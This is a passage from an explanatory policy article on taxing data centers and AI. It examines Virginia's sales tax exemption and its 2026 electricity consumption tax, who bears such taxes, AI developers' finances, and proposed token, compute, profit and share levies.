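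The difference of $632.1 million isn't necessarily money the state lost. A company that would otherwise have built in Ohio would have paid Virginia no sales tax in any case. In 2019 the commission estimated that 90 percent of the investment depended on the exemption. If that is still right, Virginia gave up only the other 10 percent, about $81 million a year, and came out $98 million ahead. If only half of the investment depended on it, the state gave up $406 million to gain about $100 million. It breaks even at roughly 80 percent. (This assumes that the $179.4 million is itself based on the 90 percent estimate.)

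Counties do much better, because they tax the buildings and the computers as property. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion from data centers this year. The tax department projects that two years of investment will bring in $5.3 billion in state and local taxes over five years, compared with $3.2 billion in exempted tax. By that count, the exemption pays for itself if at least 38 percent of the investment depended on it. But the property tax goes only to counties with data centers, so people elsewhere in Virginia share any loss to the state and get none of Loudoun's property tax.

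Each state has reason to offer an exemption because the others do. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller 2026) counts 37 states with one. The 90 percent estimate is about where companies build, not whether they build at all. If all 37 states ended their exemptions together, companies would probably still build most of the data centers, and the states would collect the tax. A state that acts alone risks losing projects to its neighbors. A few have taken limited steps anyway. Washington ended its exemption for replacement servers in July (Plautz 2026, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*), and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that Oregon paused its subsidies while it studies them.

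The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues, as other defenders do, that exempting equipment is ordinary sales tax policy. A sales tax is supposed to fall on final purchases, and a tax on a company's machinery is hidden in the price of what it sells, which may then be taxed again. Many states exempt factory machines for this reason. However, 32 of the 37 states require a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million, so a small firm that buys a few servers for its office still pays the tax. That makes the exemption hard to defend as a general rule about business equipment.

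### The tax on electricity

In 2026 Virginia's Senate and House of Delegates disagreed so strongly about the exemption that their regular session ended without a budget. In June the Senate offered to keep the exemption in return for a fee on data centers' diesel generators. The fee would have varied with the generators' emission standards and raised $582 million in its first year (Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026)). The two chambers settled on a tax on electricity instead.

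The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. Whoever is responsible for the utility account owes the tax. It also covers power that a data center generates for itself, so a company couldn't avoid it by using gas turbines like those xAI brought in near Memphis. The first $600 million collected each year goes to the state's general fund, and the state refunds the rest to data centers in proportion to what they paid.

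A 100-megawatt data center running around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. That is just under 1 percent of its revenue, based on Cleanview's estimate of what AI data centers earn.

*Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October* (Schmidt, 2026) reports that Virginia collected $91.4 million from the tax in the first four months of its fiscal year, including $66.5 million in October, and expects $600 million by the end of June. To reach that total, the state would need to collect an average of about $64 million a month for the remaining eight months, close to what it collected in October.

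If data centers pay $650 million in a year, the state refunds $50 million, and a data center that paid 1 percent of the total gets $500,000 back. Further growth in the industry then brings the state no more money from this tax, and a new data center only lowers what the existing ones owe after the refund. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* concludes from the refund and the two-year limit that lawmakers wanted to balance the budget, not discourage construction. The tax is also the same for solar power as for diesel, whereas the Senate's fee would have depended partly on how clean a generator was.

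### If data centers can move, and if they can't

The buyers' share formula gives a rough idea of who bears the $9.6 million. In this example, the data center is the buyer of a site in Virginia, and the landowners and local workers are the sellers, with an assumed supply elasticity of 0.5. If the data center could easily locate in another state, the size of its demand elasticity might be 4.5, and its share would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5), or 10 percent. If it could not locate anywhere else, the size of its demand elasticity might be 0.125, and its share would be 80 percent.

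The table divides these shares further, using invented proportions. Landowners bear three quarters of the sellers' share because construction crews can take jobs elsewhere, while land can't be moved. The data center recovers only a fifth of its share from customers because competitors in untaxed states limit what it can charge.

| | Data centers can move easily | Data centers can't move |
|---|---|---|
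| Landowners | $6.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Local workers | $2.1 million | $0.5 million |
| Developers and other companies that run data centers | $0.8 million | $6.2 million |
| Their customers | $0.2 million | $1.5 million |

The right-hand column probably better describes the tax as enacted. A finished data center can't move, and the two-year tax will end before most companies could build a replacement elsewhere. In the short run, who bears the tax also depends on contracts. Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) advises both owners and customers to check theirs. A tenant whose lease passes on electricity charges pays the tax immediately, while a landlord who agreed to a fixed price has to absorb it until the lease ends.

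A permanent tax would also affect where companies build new sites, though the evidence on how much is mixed. The commission's 90 percent estimate suggests that companies are very mobile, and Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 487* (2026) calls tax incentives a key factor in where large operators build. But the estimate dates from 2019, when other states were eager for data centers. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reported that the industry used to protect its incentives by threatening to leave, and that Senate Democrats saw an opportunity once other states began considering restrictions. Delegate Vivian Watts said in October that Virginia has "leverage we never had before" (Kutner, 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting*).

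The AI race probably also makes companies less mobile. A developer that needs power next year can't wait for a cheaper state if no other site has a grid connection ready. The rush therefore leaves developers bearing more of this tax, but households bearing more of the cost of electricity.

The effects of Virginia's sales tax exemption and of a permanent electricity tax both depend on whether companies would leave the state over a tax, which is unknown. If they would leave, the exemption is probably worth keeping, but Virginians would bear most of the electricity tax. If they would stay, they would bear the electricity tax themselves, and the exemption mostly gives money to companies that would have come anyway. A legislative subcommittee is now studying the exemption, and it could help most by updating the 2019 estimate.

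### Who carries developers' costs now

A national tax would be harder to escape by moving, so more of it would reach developers. How much they could pass on depends on competition, which has been keeping prices down. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. Better chips and models made this possible, but a company without rivals could have kept much of the saving. Users got most of it instead, although many spend it on newer and more expensive models.

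Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter of 2026 only partly support the common claim that investors pay for these low prices. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so customers covered about 97 percent of the company's operating costs and investors covered 3 percent. The company made an operating profit in the previous quarter.

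Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such a charge usually means the shares have become more valuable, so the company owes the lenders more. This shifts value from existing shareholders to the lenders, but the company hasn't spent the money on AI.

Investors carry most of the risk. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. That quarter's revenue was 12 times higher than a year earlier, so the company may grow enough to meet these commitments. If growth stalls, shareholders lose money first, then lenders and suppliers that built data centers for a customer that can't pay.

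Users would bear more if fewer developers survived. Suppose the cost of a task falls from $100 this year to a thirteenth of that, $7.69, next year. Strong competition would bring the price down to about $8. A single remaining developer could keep charging up to $100 and use the difference to repay its early investors. Some customers would leave before the price got that high, and free models would limit it further, but today's users' savings could still be temporary.

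Failed investments would spread the cost differently. Suppose shareholders put $4 billion into a data center and lenders put in $6 billion. If demand is weak and the building sells for $5 billion, the shareholders lose their full $4 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. Pension funds buy both shares and loans of this kind. If a pension depends on how the investments perform, the retiree bears the loss. If a state has guaranteed its teachers' pensions, taxpayers, including those who have never used a chatbot, have to make up the shortfall.

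### Taxes on computing, profits and shares

Members of Congress and economists have suggested taxing AI at several points between the data center and the shareholder.

| What the tax is on | Who pays first | Who probably bears most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, or paid access to models | Developers | Customers, once developers can add capacity freely |
| Computing bought from data centers | Companies that rent computing | Their customers, in the long run |
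| Excess profit | Companies with unusually high returns | Their shareholders |
| Shares in AI companies, once | The companies, by issuing new shares | Whoever owns shares when the news comes out |
| Consumption in general | Shops and other sellers | Anyone who spends money |

Customers would bear more of a token tax over time. While chips and power are scarce, the supply elasticity might be 0.2 and the demand elasticity 0.8 in absolute value, so customers would bear 20 percent of the tax. Once companies could build freely, the supply elasticity might rise to 3.2 and the customers' share to 80 percent.

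A fixed tax per token would also grow quickly relative to the price as prices fell. At a price of $10 per million tokens, a tax of 10 cents is 1 percent. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, to 77 cents, the tax would be 13 percent of it. After another such year, the price would be about 6 cents, less than the tax. A percentage tax avoids this, but it raises less money as prices fall unless people use much more AI.

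Token taxes also have gaps. Faivre and Cen point out that these taxes don't cover the training of new models and could encourage companies to build AI in-house. A tax on computing bought from data centers would cover training, but the largest developers could avoid it by using their own data centers, unless the law taxed that use too.

An excess-profit tax applies only to returns above some normal level. As with Anthropic's book settlement, a company couldn't recover the cost by raising its prices, so its shareholders would probably bear it. But the excess is hard to find. The tax would have collected nothing on Anthropic's operations in the third quarter of 2026, when the company made a loss. Much of the unusual profit from the race has gone to companies that sell scarce inputs, such as memory chips and capacity from existing power plants. A tax limited to developers would miss that profit,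 and some of the largest memory makers are outside the United States.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. If a company with 900 million shares worth $100 each had to give the fund a 10% stake, it would issue 100 million new shares. The company would still be worth $90 billion, but each share would fall to $90, and current shareholders, including pension funds, would bear that loss. The company would pay no cash and have no new reason to raise its prices.

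The fund would start with $9 billion, which could grow or disappear along with the company. It would also give the government a financial interest in the profits of companies it regulates. The levy affects future investment only if investors expect another one, in which case they will pay less for new shares and developers will find it harder to raise money. Sam Altman's proposed American Equity Fund, which OpenAI has recently revived, would also share out the gains from owning AI companies.

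In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider a more distant future in which machines can do nearly all work. Taxes on wages, which governments now depend on heavily, would raise less revenue. They find that in the first stage, taxes on consumption could take over, because people would still spend money even if most of it came from owning capital. Shareholders would pay such a tax when they spend their gains. It would also take a larger share of income from poor people, who save less, so a government would probably have to return some of the revenue to them.

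In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output, for example to build more computers, and human spending becomes too small a tax base. They compare a direct tax on these systems to harvesting a fish stock. If the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year and people take 4 percent, it still grows by 6 percent and they can take more later. How much to take depends on how people weigh income now against later income. The theory describes an economy that doesn't exist yet, so it gives little guidance on a tax for 2027.

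### Matching the tax to the harm

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax meant to change behavior should be applied as close as possible to the harm, while a tax meant to share gains can be applied to profits. For data centers, a tax on electricity use encourages efficient models, but it doesn't stop a developer from requesting power in five places and using it in one. A tax on reserved capacity would discourage the extra requests, much as Ohio's minimum payments do. Neither tax would directly address turbine smoke or the loss of entry-level jobs. Some economists prefer an automation tax to address the job losses.

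Electricity and water use are the easiest to measure, because utilities already meter them. But metering doesn't separate use for AI from other uses, such as email, and a gallon of water matters more in Tucson than in Michigan. Taxes that start at a certain model size or amount of computing encourage companies to stay just below that threshold. Faivre and Cen doubt that a tax is appropriate for some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, since it could suggest that a company is allowed to violate people's rights if it pays.

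The money may also never reach the people who were harmed. Revenue from Virginia's tax goes into the general fund, which can pay for anything in the state budget. Divided among Virginia's roughly 3.4 million households, $600 million would be about $176 each, roughly half of what higher capacity prices added for the example household in PJM. A law can reserve revenue for a specific purpose, as California did with part of a 2016 tobacco tax. Revenue could also pay for oversight. Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million for 2026, about as much as Virginia's tax should raise in six days.

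Reserving the money takes political effort, and the households, workers and neighbors who would benefit are scattered and have trouble organizing. AI companies can afford to lobby for exemptions that shift the tax onto smaller firms. But proponents have one advantage in the Senate, which can pass tax legislation by a simple majority through a budget procedure.

### Innovation and rivalry with China

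Opponents say that taxing AI would slow a technology that could make everyone richer. Higher costs leave developers with less to spend on research, and some customers who would have benefited from AI won't buy it. A small tax would have only a minor direct effect on prices. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, a tax that raised costs by 1 percent would make users wait about a day and a half longer for prices to fall to a given level, and a 10 percent increase would make them wait about two weeks longer. But this assumes that costs keep falling just as fast after the tax. If developers responded by cutting research, the delay would grow every year, and nobody has good evidence on how large that effect would be.

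The National Taxpayers Union also presents data center taxes as a matter of international competition. A tax that only American developers pay would help their Chinese rivals, at least a little. Congress could reduce this advantage by taxing sales to American customers, whoever made the model, and exempting exports. A sales tax would still miss open models, some of the best of which are Chinese, because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. A tax on electricity would cover open models run in American data centers.

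A one-time levy on shares wouldn't raise the cost of training the next model, so the argument about China applies to it mainly because investors might fear another levy. The argument is stronger against a tax intended to slow the race, because American developers would slow down and Chinese ones might not. A tax that only paid for local damage could be much smaller.

Some data centers would move abroad if American taxes rose far enough. A county like Loudoun would lose tax revenue and jobs. Demand for power would also fall, so households in the rest of PJM might pay less for electricity.
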